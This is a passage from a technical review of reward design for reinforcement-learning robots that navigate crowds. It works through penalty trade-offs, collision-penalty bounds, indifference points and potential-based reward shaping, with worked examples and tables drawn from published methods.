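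One compromise between the two rules is to sum the penalties but use a steeper curve, so that the closest steps dominate the total. Under SARL's line, one step at 0.05 m adds the same penalty as three at 0.15 m, and under the exponential from the previous section it adds the same as five. *RANGER* applies the closest-approach rule over a shorter period, covering only the current plan and starting afresh with the next one, so a robot that lingers near people is penalized again.

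Measurements of trained robots show that one summary of an episode is not enough. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and revise reward functions for Liu and colleagues' network. In crowds whose members varied in size and speed and could change their goals, the best of these rewards cut collisions from 7.9% to 4.5% of episodes. The average closest distance to a person barely changed, from 0.44 m to 0.42 m, but the share of time the robot spent in people's predicted paths rose from 4.2% to 7.7%.

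## Setting the weights: the trades a reward function accepts

Every reward function implies trade-offs like EvoNav's, and a designer can work out many of them before training. The designer writes down two things the robot could do, computes the return of each, and sees which is higher. Repeating this for several pairs shows, for example, how long a detour can be before a close pass earns a higher return.

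Teams often skip this step. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Eight teams told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. Weights found this way suit the algorithm, training time and scenes the team used, and may imply very different trades elsewhere.

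### A detour or a close pass

Suppose a robot using SARL's standard reward is 8 s from its goal. It can go straight on and spend the next second 0.1 m from somebody, or take a detour that adds 2 s and keeps it clear of everyone. Steps last 0.25 s, and the discount factor is 0.9 per second.

The detour delays the goal reward from 8 s to 10 s, so it costs

0.9⁸ − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.430 − 0.349 = 0.082.

The close pass lasts four steps, and the printed formula charges 0.05 for each. With discounting, the total is

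0.05 × (1 + 0.974 + 0.949 + 0.924) = 0.19.

The detour therefore has the higher return. The two routes have equal returns when the penalty per step is 0.021, which is 0.082 divided by the sum in brackets, 3.85. SARL's formula assigns that penalty to a clearance of 0.16 m. The robot should take the detour if the clearance is smaller than that and otherwise go straight on.

The break-even clearance also depends on how far away the goal is. A 2 s detour lowers the discounted goal reward by 0.19 × 0.9^T when the goal is T seconds away, so the loss grows as the robot gets closer. The break-even clearance is 0.19 m when the goal is 20 s away and 0.12 m when it is 2 s away. The robot should therefore pass people more closely near the end of its journey, although people there dislike close passes just as much. This is a side effect of using the discount as the only incentive to hurry.

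A designer can also run the calculation backwards, from the trade to the weight. Suppose the discomfort distance is to be 0.45 m, and the robot should be willing to spend 2 s to avoid one second at 0.3 m when its goal is 8 s away. The penalty at 0.3 m must then be 0.021 per step, or 0.085 per second. A linear penalty with this value is

−0.57 × (0.45 − d) × step length,

where d is the clearance in metres and the step length is in seconds. It is worth checking what else this weight implies. One second at 0.1 m now costs 0.19, as it does under SARL's printed formula, and would justify a detour of about 5.6 s. If that seems too long, the designer needs a different curve, because a smaller weight would also change the trade at 0.3 m.

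### Step length and discount

SARL's printed formula penalizes the robot at each step, while the version coded in *RelationalGraphLearning* multiplies each penalty by the step length. The table shows the trade above under both versions.

| Penalty | Step length | Cost of 1 s at 0.1 m | Break-even clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 0.25 s | 0.19 | 0.16 m |
| Printed formula | 0.1 s | 0.48 | 0.18 m |
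| Coded formula | 0.25 s | 0.048 | 0.03 m |
| Coded formula | 0.1 s | 0.048 | 0.03 m |

Under the coded formula, a robot should pass somebody at a distance of 4 cm to save 2 s. The baseline version of SARL in the code for *stranger danger* uses the same formula, so the weaker penalty also appears in later work. When that code scores a possible action, it also checks for arrival before it checks for contact, so an action that reaches the goal while touching somebody scores +1 instead of −0.25.

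The discount needs the same care. Chen and colleagues tie it to the robot's preferred speed, so rewards lose value half as fast for a robot that prefers 0.5 m/s as for one that prefers 1 m/s. With a goal 8 m away, a 2 s delay reduces the discounted goal reward by 0.043 for the slower robot and 0.082 for the faster one. If a programmer applied a discount of 0.9 at every 0.25 s step, a goal 8 s away would be worth only 0.034, less than the penalty for a single step spent 0.1 m from a person.

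Many programs define the discount per step. A factor of 0.99 per step amounts to 0.96 per second with 0.25 s steps and 0.90 with 0.1 s steps. To change the step length without changing the trades, a designer should multiply every per-step penalty by the ratio of the new step length to the old one, and raise the per-step discount factor to the power of the same ratio. Rewards per metre of progress and one-off rewards, such as those for the goal and for a collision, stay the same.

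### Saving time at the risk of a collision

The same method gives the price of collision risk. Leave the separation penalty aside and suppose that the direct route, which takes 8 s, carries some chance q of an immediate collision, while the 10 s detour carries none. A collision costs the robot 0.25 and also the goal reward, worth 0.43. The two routes are equal when

0.430 − q × (0.25 + 0.430) = 0.349,

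which gives q = 12%. Under the standard reward, the robot should accept a collision risk of up to 12% in order to save 2 s. If the designer wanted to accept no more than 0.1%, the collision penalty would have to be about 81, or 81 times the goal reward.

Robots trained with the standard reward can collide in far fewer than 12% of crossings. SARL's collision rate was 1% or less, because a crossing with five people usually offers a safe route that takes little extra time. The trade between collision risk and time matters when safe routes are slow, as they are in dense crowds.

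### An attempt or standing still

Knox and colleagues recommend checking the most basic choice, whether to set off at all. They start with pairs of trips that almost anyone would rank in the same order. A car that stays parked is better than one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, so the parked car should have the higher return. In seven of the nine published reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, the crash had the higher return, mainly because the car collected rewards for driving before it crashed.

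A reward function can pass this test and still be far too lenient, so they also compute an indifference point. This is the chance of success, p, at which an attempt has the same expected return as staying put:

return for staying put = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash.

If p is 0.9, for example, the reward function favours setting off whenever the car would crash on fewer than one trip in ten. Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point to a distance driven per crash and compared it with that of human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

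For a crowd robot with no rewards other than those for the goal and for a collision, standing still returns zero. The indifference point is then

p = collision penalty ÷ (collision penalty + goal reward).

SARL's rewards of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision give a break-even success probability, p, of 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%, so an attempt breaks even when the robot collides four times out of five. Rewards of +10 and −20 raise p to 67%. If the robot should set off only when it would collide at most once in 1,000 attempts, p must be 0.999, and the collision penalty must be 999 times the goal reward.

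Progress rewards lower the indifference point because the robot keeps the reward it earned before the collision. The table assumes an 8 m route with collisions halfway along it, and leaves out discounting, separation penalties and per-step penalties.

| Reward function | Goal | Collision | Progress, per metre | Success needed, without progress | Success needed, with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
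| SARL | +1 | −0.25 | none | 20% | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues | +10 | −20 | +2 | 67% | 32% |
| H2INT | +10 | −20 | +4 | 67% | 9% |
| iCrowdNav | +20 | −20 | +3.2 | 50% | 14% |

Despite its larger collision penalty, H2INT has a lower indifference point than SARL once progress counts. A robot that collides after 5 m has already earned 20 points for progress, which cancels the penalty. If it collides after 6 m, its return is +4, compared with zero for standing still. The reward function thus passes the test of Knox and colleagues for a collision halfway along this route but fails it for a collision three-quarters of the way along. To reach a tolerance of one collision in 1,000, H2INT's penalty would have to be about 42,000. (A progress reward can avoid this problem if it is potential-based, as the next section explains.)

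These percentages describe when an attempt is better than no attempt. A trained robot will usually do much better than its indifference point, because collisions still lower its return. The percentages also depend on whether the discount is included. Knox and colleagues leave it out because they regard it as an aid to learning and not part of the task, but in SARL's reward the discount makes the robot hurry. Including it raises SARL's indifference point from 20% to 28%, assuming collisions happen after 4 s and arrival after 8 s.

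The training program can also leave out episodes in which the robot stands still until time runs out. *RelationalGraphLearning* stores an episode for training only if it ends at the goal or in a collision, so after the imitation phase the value network never learns from one that timed out. With such a program, the reward function's indifference point may not predict what the robot learns.

### Colliding to end the episode

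A collision usually ends the episode, so the robot receives no further penalties. Suppose people surround the robot at a clearance of 0.1 m, and it will need another 8 s to reach its goal once they move on. Under SARL's printed formula, waiting incurs a penalty of about 0.2 per second. If the wait will last more than about 3.2 s, colliding immediately has a higher return, even though the robot would reach its goal by waiting. Under the coded formula, this threshold is about 13 s.

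The Farama Foundation's documentation for highway-env, a driving simulator, gives this danger as a reason to forbid negative rewards. The simulator's rewards are normally between 0 and 1, a range justified there on the grounds that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true only if the robot's actions cannot change the length of the episode. In a crossing task, a constant bonus rewards the robot for taking longer. If SARL's reward included an extra 0.05 at every step, loitering for 30 s would return 1.84, while going straight to the goal would return 1.53.

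A larger collision penalty is a safer remedy. SARL's separation penalty never exceeds 0.1 per step, so even waiting forever just short of contact adds up to a discounted penalty of at most 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.974) = 3.85. If the collision penalty is larger than that, colliding immediately can never have a higher return than waiting.

### A bound on the collision penalty

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) extends this reasoning to collisions that happen some time after the mistake that caused them. A robot moving at full speed may already be unable to stop before it hits someone. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable. They assume that the robot's actions have fully predictable results, and that every irrecoverable state leads to a collision within H steps. After a collision, the robot stays where it is and receives a penalty C at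 every step forever.

Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest rewards the robot can receive in one step before a collision, and let γ be the discount factor per step. The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the robot can earn at most r_max for H steps and then pays C for ever. Its return is at most [r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H] ÷ (1 − γ).
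2. After a safe action, the robot can avoid collisions for ever. Even if it earns only r_min at every step, its return is r_min ÷ (1 − γ).
3. The safe action has the higher return if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γ^H − r_max.

With SARL's values, r_max is 1, r_min is −0.1, and γ is 0.974 per step. If the robot needs 1 s to stop, H is 4 and γ^H is 0.9. The bound is then 1.1 ÷ 0.9 − 1 = 0.22 per step.

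This figure is easy to misuse, because most crowd simulators end the episode at a collision and apply the penalty only once. That single penalty has to equal the discounted sum of the repeated penalties it replaces, C ÷ (1 − γ), which is 8.5 here. Thomas and colleagues' program assigns this total to unsafe states. If the robot needs 4 s of warning instead of 1 s, the total rises to 26, because a later collision is discounted more when the robot decides.

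The bound is sufficient but often larger than necessary, because it allows for a robot that earns the maximum reward at every step before it collides. SARL's robot can earn +1 only by reaching its goal, which ends the episode, so it earns nothing positive before a collision. The penalty therefore only has to outweigh the worst possible wait. A penalty of 3.85 ÷ 0.9 = 4.3 is enough, which is still 17 times SARL's actual penalty.

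Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*. Like Thomas and colleagues, they assume predictable dynamics and a limit on how long a robot can take to fail once failure is unavoidable. Under these assumptions, some finite penalty is always enough to make every optimal policy avoid failure whenever it can. Any larger penalty also works, without making the robot needlessly cautious. The policy is still the best of those that never fail, because a robot that never fails never incurs the penalty.

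The threshold in their proof grows exponentially with the ratio between the time to failure and the time over which future rewards count. For a failure 4 s ahead, a discount factor of 0.9 per second multiplies the required penalty by about 1.5. With 0.25 s steps, a factor of 0.9 per step multiplies it by 5.4, and a factor of 0.5 per step multiplies it by more than 65,000. If a robot ignores distant dangers, raising the discount factor may therefore work better than increasing the penalty further.

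### Why these guarantees weaken in a crowd

Both proofs require at least one policy that never leads to a collision. There may be no such policy in a crowd, because someone can turn suddenly or walk into a robot that is standing still. Every policy then incurs the collision penalty some of the time, and changing the size of the penalty can change which policy is best.

The table shows three options for a robot that is 8 s from its goal. P is the collision penalty, and any collision happens immediately.

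| Option | Collision risk | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, 8 s | 2% | 0.422 − 0.02P |
| Detour, 10 s | 0.5% | 0.347 − 0.005P |
| Standing still | 0.1% | −0.001P |

The direct route is best if the penalty P is below 5, the detour if P is between 5 and 87, and standing still if P is above 87. If the detour and standing still carried no risk, as in the situation the theorems describe, the detour would be best for every P above 3.7. When every option carries at least a small risk, the designer has to choose P from a range with both a lower and an upper limit.

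The same caveat applies to the penalty of 999 for a tolerance of one collision in 1,000. With that penalty, the robot in the table should stand still, because even its safest route is riskier than the designer allows. That may be right near frail people. Otherwise, the designer needs to reconsider the tolerance or make safer routes possible, for example by lowering the robot's speed.

Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty is also a poor way to set a permitted level of risk. In their example, an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take a reward of 1 and then fail. The designer allows it to take the reward with a probability of 10%. The best policy is to always take the reward if the penalty is below 10, and never to take it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the agent's return is the same whatever it does, so training could produce anything from constant safety to constant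 failure, and no penalty reliably produces the permitted 10%. Designers can set such a limit directly with constraints, which a later section covers.

A different approach is to ask for the lowest possible chance of failure, even if it cannot be zero. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty for this aim in tasks without discounting, where every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. Its size is

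(R_max − R_min) × D ÷ K.

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards in the task. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, in steps. K measures how much control the agent has. It is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely, taken at the state where that difference is greatest. The penalty is larger when the agent has less control, because the agent needs a stronger incentive to make a choice that improves its chances only slightly.

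With rewards between −0.1 and 1 and episodes of 120 steps, the penalty is 132 if K is 1. If changing the policy alters the chance of a collision by only one percentage point, K is 0.01 and the penalty is 13,200. Strictly, K is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the formula can't be used to set an exact penalty for a crowd robot, but it does show why unpredictable surroundings call for larger penalties. Minimizing collisions is also a questionable aim here, because if running out of time counts as a safe ending, the policy with the fewest collisions may be one that never leaves the starting point.

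Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested an agent in a small grid where it had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. In some runs, a random action sometimes replaced the one the agent had chosen. As this happened more often, their program settled on a larger penalty and the agent took longer, safer routes. Failures still increased because the agent started next to the lava, and even a larger penalty could not always keep random actions from moving it in.

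### Why a large penalty can stall learning

A penalty may leave the best policy unchanged and still prevent the robot from finding it. Suppose that early in training the robot reaches its goal in 30% of attempts and collides in the rest. Standing still returns zero. If we ignore discounting, an attempt returns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.13 with SARL's penalty, which is better than standing still. With a penalty of 999, the average is about −699, which is far worse. A robot that learns to stand still stops gathering the experience it needs to improve.

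Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured this trade-off in the lava grid, with penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones slowed training. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical difficulties, although their theorem places no upper limit on the penalty.

Rare, large penalties also make returns very noisy. If a robot collides once in 1,000 attempts, with a penalty of 999 and a goal reward of 1, its average return is zero, but the standard deviation of a single episode's return is about 32. A 2 s detour changes the return by only 0.08. Reducing the standard error of the average return to 0.08 would take about 150,000 episodes, whereas SARL's reinforcement learning phase lasted 10,000. Methods that learn from single steps, as SARL does, use data more efficiently, but they face a similar problem. When a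 network has to represent values from −999 to 1, an error as large as the whole goal reward can be small relative to that range.

### Raising the penalty during training

Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small collision penalty and raising it gradually to its true value. The true penalty comes from the risk people would accept in the real world, and the smaller ones are temporary aids to learning. Once the penalty reaches its final value, the robot trains on the intended reward, so the schedule does not change which policy is best. They also suggest starting from a policy that is already fairly good. They did not test either idea in the paper.

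The indifference point gives a way to pace the increase. If the current policy succeeds in a share s of its attempts and collides in the rest, an attempt has a higher return than standing still as long as

collision penalty < goal reward × s ÷ (1 − s).

For a goal reward of 1, the limit is 1 when the robot succeeds half the time, 9 at 90%, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. A designer could measure the success rate at regular intervals and keep the penalty at, say, half the limit until the penalty reaches its true value.

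This may help explain why SARL's small penalty works in training. SARL begins by imitating ORCA, which succeeded in only 43% of crossings when people could not see the robot. At that success rate, crossing is better than standing still only if the penalty is below 0.43 ÷ 0.57 = 0.75. SARL's penalty of 0.25 is well below this limit, but a penalty of 1 would exceed it. SARL later succeeded in every test crossing in that setting, so a much larger penalty would have been possible by the end of training.

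Some programs adjust the penalty themselves. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' program starts the penalty at zero and tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated or received so far. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest value minus the highest, so the penalty grows as the agent discovers larger possible gains or losses. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. Over ten training runs per method, their agent failed far less often than one trained with a fixed penalty of 1. It also earned lower returns, partly because the task rewarded movement towards the goal and the agent took longer routes.

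Thomas and colleagues' program recalculates C after each episode from the largest and smallest rewards seen so far. Both programs base the penalty on the scale of the task's rewards rather than the robot's current success rate, so it may still rise too early for a robot that collides often. Methods that tune the weight to meet a set collision limit belong with constraint methods.

A schedule also creates a problem for programs that learn from stored experience. *RelationalGraphLearning* saves the reward with each step and keeps up to 100,000 steps, or roughly 2,000 episodes, so after the penalty increases, most of the stored collisions still carry the old value. The program should recalculate those rewards whenever the penalty changes, or the robot will keep learning from the old value.

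## Rewarding changes in risk instead of risk itself

A separation penalty changes which policy is best. In the previous section's first example, a robot with SARL's goal reward should take a 2 s detour to avoid passing somebody at 0.1 m. Without the separation penalty, and with no risk of a collision, it should go straight on. A designer who wants to protect people's comfort intends this change, but it is a side effect for one who only wants the robot to learn faster. A reward for changes in risk can avoid this side effect, because the robot loses reward when the risk rises and gets it back when the risk falls.

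### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the form such a reward must take. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds this shaping term to the reward at every step:

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state).

By the theorem, a policy is best with F if and only if it is best without F. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other shaping term that depends on the transition between states may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

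It is important that the reward count both increases and decreases in risk. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point. A crowd robot could do much the same if it were rewarded for backing away from people but not penalized for approaching them.

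To discourage the agent from getting close to people, a designer can set the potential to −C, where C increases with risk. The shaping term is then the current value of C minus γ times its next value.

### The proof and a five-step pass

Suppose an episode runs through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

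The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to the potential of every state between the start and the end. This leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return. The robot cannot change where it started, so this amount is the same for every policy, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

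The table shows a robot passing one person in five steps. C is SARL's printed separation penalty with its sign reversed, γ is 0.974 per step, and the clearance before the first step is 0.30 m. The last column omits the factor γ, which gives the difference form discussed below.

| Step | Clearance afterwards | C afterwards | Ordinary penalty | Potential-based term | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
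| 1 | 0.15 m | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0.10 m | 0.050 | −0.050 | −0.024 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.05 m | 0.075 | −0.075 | −0.023 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 0.15 m | 0.025 | −0.025 | +0.051 | +0.050 |
| 5 | 0.30 m | 0 | 0 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Discounted total | | | −0.168 | 0 | −0.004 |

The potential-based term subtracts about 0.07 from the robot's reward as it approaches the person and adds the same amount back as it leaves. The total would also be zero if the robot had passed at 0.01 m, or had stood beside the person for a minute before leaving. A potential-based term therefore cannot make a fully trained robot keep its distance. If people's comfort matters for its own sake, the designer has to put it in the part of the reward that defines the task.

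This is why Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify the true reward and the shaping reward separately and report the return under each. They judged that 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed used shaping, for example to keep the car near the middle of its lane or to discourage lane changes. Good drivers usually follow such rules, but a car sometimes has to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian.

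### What shaping can still do

The total is the same for every policy, but its timing can help the robot learn. In the table, the first loss comes at the step in which the robot enters the discomfort zone, well before it could learn the same thing from a collision. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, for a learner that keeps its value estimates in a table, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to using the potential as the first estimate of every state's value. The equivalence holds if the learner chooses actions by comparing their values.

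A good potential is therefore a good estimate of each state's value. Klassen notes that if the potential equalled the best achievable return from every state, the shaped value would be zero everywhere and learning would be easy. This suggests scaling a risk penalty by the return the robot would lose in a collision. With SARL's rewards and a goal 8 s away, a collision lowers the robot's return by 0.68, including the lost goal reward. A state with a 10% chance of an immediate collision should then have a potential about 0.07 lower than a safe one. The theorem holds at any scale, but a badly scaled potential misleads the agent early in training.

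The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma stresses that the proofs show which shaping terms are harmless but don't establish which ones help. Changes that make no difference in theory can also affect neural networks. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the whole potential measurably changed how well shaping worked.

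### The factor γ

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, state that the γ in the shaping term must be the discount factor the agent itself uses. If the designer uses another number g instead, the potential-based term with Φ = −C gains an extra

(γ − g) × C(next state)

at every step. When g is too large, this is a small penalty for risk. When g is too small, it is a reward for risk.

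The mistake is easy to make with SARL, whose published discount factor of 0.9 per second amounts to 0.974 per step. If a programmer copied 0.9 into the shaping term, the robot would earn 0.074 × C at every step, so it would get more reward by staying close to people.

### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof requires the final potential to be zero. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) shows how a nonzero final potential can lead an agent to choose the wrong goal. One goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent starts from a potential of zero, so it receives 100 + 10γ for the first goal and 1,000γ for the second. It prefers the second, worthless goal whenever γ is above about 0.10.

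Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but found that this does not solve the problem, because it only moves the leftover term back one step, to the potential of the state just before the end. Many crowd rewards contain this error because they are lists of mutually exclusive cases, so the final step gives only the goal reward or the collision penalty.

The correct rule is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode stops, including when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue through it. When Φ is −C, the robot's final shaping reward then cancels the penalty that the shaping term had already applied. This happens even when the episode ends because the robot hits somebody, but the separate collision penalty still applies in full.

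This rule also fixes the progress rewards of the previous section. Suppose there is no discounting and the designer awards H2INT's 4 points per metre through a potential that starts at zero. If the robot collides after 5 m, its potential falls from 20 to zero in the last step, and it loses all 20 progress points. Only the collision penalty remains, so its return is −20, compared with zero for standing still. A robot that completes the 8 m route loses its 32 progress points and keeps the 10 for the goal. The indifference point rises from 9% to 67%, the same as with no progress reward.

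*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the rule for tasks that give a reward only for reaching the goal. If the final potential is zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, whether the agent nearly got there or never moved. The paper's method keeps non-zero final potentials, which gives up the guarantee but has a stronger effect on learning speed. In a crowd, this brings back the problem that a robot can benefit from progress made before a collision.

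### What the robot can observe

Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for tasks in which the agent observes the full state. Robots in crowds rarely do, because they may miss people hidden behind others and cannot observe where anyone is going.

The cancellation above, however, still holds when the potential uses information hidden from the robot. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the average return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies should stay the same. Hidden information is more likely to cause problems during training. A value network that receives no information about a person cannot predict the shaping reward for moving away from that person, so the shaping term acts like noise.

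### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to change the potential as training proceeds, for instance by weakening the shaping gradually or by using a danger predictor that is still learning. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is safe if the program uses the potential of each state at the time the robot was there:

F = γ × Φ(next state, time of arrival) − Φ(present state, time of its own arrival).

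Each potential then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as before. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with random potentials that never converged. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), Müller and Kudenko rely on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

Bahrpeyma describes a program that, when learning from stored experience, updates the potential of the next state but keeps the old potential of the current state. The potentials then no longer cancel, and the guarantee fails. Recomputing both with the current potential function restores the correct form for that moment, although the learner's rewards then change slightly over time.

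Researchers have also got these guarantees wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how, in 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion could change the best policy. As a simpler remedy, they proposed reducing the shaping to zero by the end of training.

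A newer method in Bahrpeyma's review, called generalized reward matching, takes any bonus or penalty and cancels it later in the same episode. Applied to a separation penalty, it would follow each penalty with a larger bonus to make up for the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.974 per step, a penalty of 0.05 would require a bonus of 0.085 if cancelled 20 steps later. Like any method that leaves the best policy unchanged, this would help the robot learn about risk without making it keep a greater distance once trained.

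### Does PSS-Social meet the conditions?

PSS-Social, the method for very dense crowds in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, is the clearest attempt to use potential-based shaping in crowd navigation. Its potential is

Φ = −w × (distance to goal) − η × (weighted costs of the intimate and personal zones),

where w is a weight and η is the factor that shrinks the costs when many people are near. The shaping term has the correct form, with the same γ as the return. The factor η does no harm either, because it depends only on the state.

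The team does not claim the guarantee. They point out that the theorem covers fully observed tasks, whereas their potential uses the simulator's complete state and their robot observes only part of it. This may be the less serious problem, for the reason given above.

The final potential is a clearer breach, because the published algorithm never sets it to zero. At the last step of an episode, the algorithm computes the potential from the actual positions of the robot and the people, uses it in the reward, and then resets the scene. The return therefore keeps a leftover term, γ^T × Φ(s_T), multiplied by the shaping weight. This term penalizes the robot for running out of time far from its goal and for ending an episode close to people. Both effects may be welcome, but they change the task. For example, a robot about to reach a crowded goal could gain by waiting for people to leave.

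The algorithm also changes the weight β of the shaping term during training, updating it once per round of data collection. Each of its 64 simulators runs for 2,048 steps per round and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so no more than about one episode in 20 spans two rounds. Training has about 92 rounds, so the mismatch in β within those episodes is only about 1% of its total change, which is negligible. If β fell to zero by the end of training, the leftover at the end of each episode would also disappear from the final reward.

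Under the theorem, the best policy is the same with or without shaping, which fits the small effect that shaping had at the crowd sizes used in training.

### The difference form

Some designers leave out γ and pay the robot for the plain change in a risk cost:

reward at step t = −λ × (C_t − C_(t−1)),

where λ is a weight. It looks almost the same as the potential-based term, but the sum no longer cancels completely.

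Let S be the discounted sum of the costs after each step:

S = C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + … + γ^(T−1) C_T.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. The charges for the new costs add up to −λS.
2. The refunds for the old costs add up to λ(C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … + γ^(T−1) C_(T−1)). Apart from C₀, these are the terms of γS without its last one, so the refunds equal λ(C₀ + γS − γ^T C_T).
3. Adding the two gives

λC₀ − λ(1 − γ)S − λγ^T C_T.

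The term λC₀ is a constant that the robot cannot affect. The middle term is an ordinary penalty of λ(1 − γ)C at every step, and the last term penalizes the risk at the end. In the five-step pass, where λ is 1 and the final cost is zero, the middle term is 0.026 × 0.168 = 0.004, which matches the total in the table.

The difference form subtracts λC from the robot's reward when it enters a risky place and adds λC back when it leaves. Each step of delay in leaving reduces the discounted value of that later reward by a fraction 1 − γ, and this loss is the penalty for staying.

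Soualhi and colleagues use this form with λ = 15 and γ = 0.99, so their robot in effect receives a penalty of 0.15C per step, plus the end penalty. The per-step penalty therefore depends on the discount factor. With the same λ, it would be 1.5C at γ = 0.9 and 0.015C at γ = 0.999. A designer who changes the discount factor without adjusting λ also changes how much the robot avoids people.

The penalty at the end of an episode can matter more than the running penalty. In Soualhi and colleagues' reward, the last step gives only +10 for reaching the goal or −10 for a collision, so the end penalty depends on C one step earlier. Suppose the robot is one step from its goal with C at 0.3, and C would fall evenly to 0.2 if it waited for ten steps. Waiting gains it about 1.4 in reward for lowering C and loses it about 1.0 by delaying the goal reward, so the robot should wait. This reason to wait would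 disappear if the term were potential-based with a final potential of zero.

Soualhi and colleagues chose the difference form because an earlier review noted that it can give less noisy learning signals. They also argue that it does not encourage the robot to stall where the cost is high. The derivation supports the second point, since stalling there delays the reward for leaving. Their progress reward, the reduction in distance to the goal, has the same form. It acts as a penalty of 0.01 per step for every metre that remains, which encourages the robot to hurry.

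### A cost built from Hall's zones

The cost C in this method comes from a map of the robot's surroundings. Each person adds four overlapping Gaussians to the map:

| Zone | Distance at the peak | Width σ | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 m | 0.90 m | 0.05 |

Together they give a cost of 0.62 at the person's centre, 0.42 at 0.45 m, 0.22 at 1 m and 0.05 at 2.6 m. At each step, the program

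1. adds up the costs of everyone within 5 m at each point of a grid with 0.1 m cells;
2. squashes each total x to 1 − e^(−x);
3. takes a weighted average over the whole 5 m disc, with more weight near the robot;
4. multiplies the change in this average since the last step by −15.

C mainly measures how crowded the area is and depends little on how close the nearest person is. The weights in the average follow a Gaussian around the robot with a σ of two thirds of the sensor range, or 3.3 m, so a point 1 m away counts almost as much as the robot's own position. If the only person in range moves from 0.5 m to 1 m away, the cost at the robot's own position falls by almost half, but C falls by only about 3%. One person beside the robot gives a C of about 0.06, while 15 people spread over the disc give just under 0.5.

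### Four rewards compared

Soualhi and colleagues compared this reward with three others: one with no social term, one with Nishimura and Yonetani's distance penalty, and one with Maddumage and colleagues' relative-velocity penalty. All four used the same goal, collision and progress rewards.

They trained two networks with each reward. AttnGraph is Liu and colleagues' attention network, and MultiSoc is a graph network that can also control several robots. The robot shared the space with 15 people who followed ORCA and either crossed a circle or walked along a corridor. Anyone who reached a destination received a new one. The robot observed people's positions but not their velocities. The team trained each combination three times, for 10 million steps each time, and tested every policy on the same 100 episodes. The table gives mean success (with its standard deviation across training runs),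 mean path length, and mean minimum distance to a person.

| Network | Social term | Circle: success | Circle: path (m) | Circle: minimum distance (m) | Corridor: success | Corridor: path (m) | Corridor: minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph | none | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 11.78 | 0.48 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 15.35 | 0.16 |
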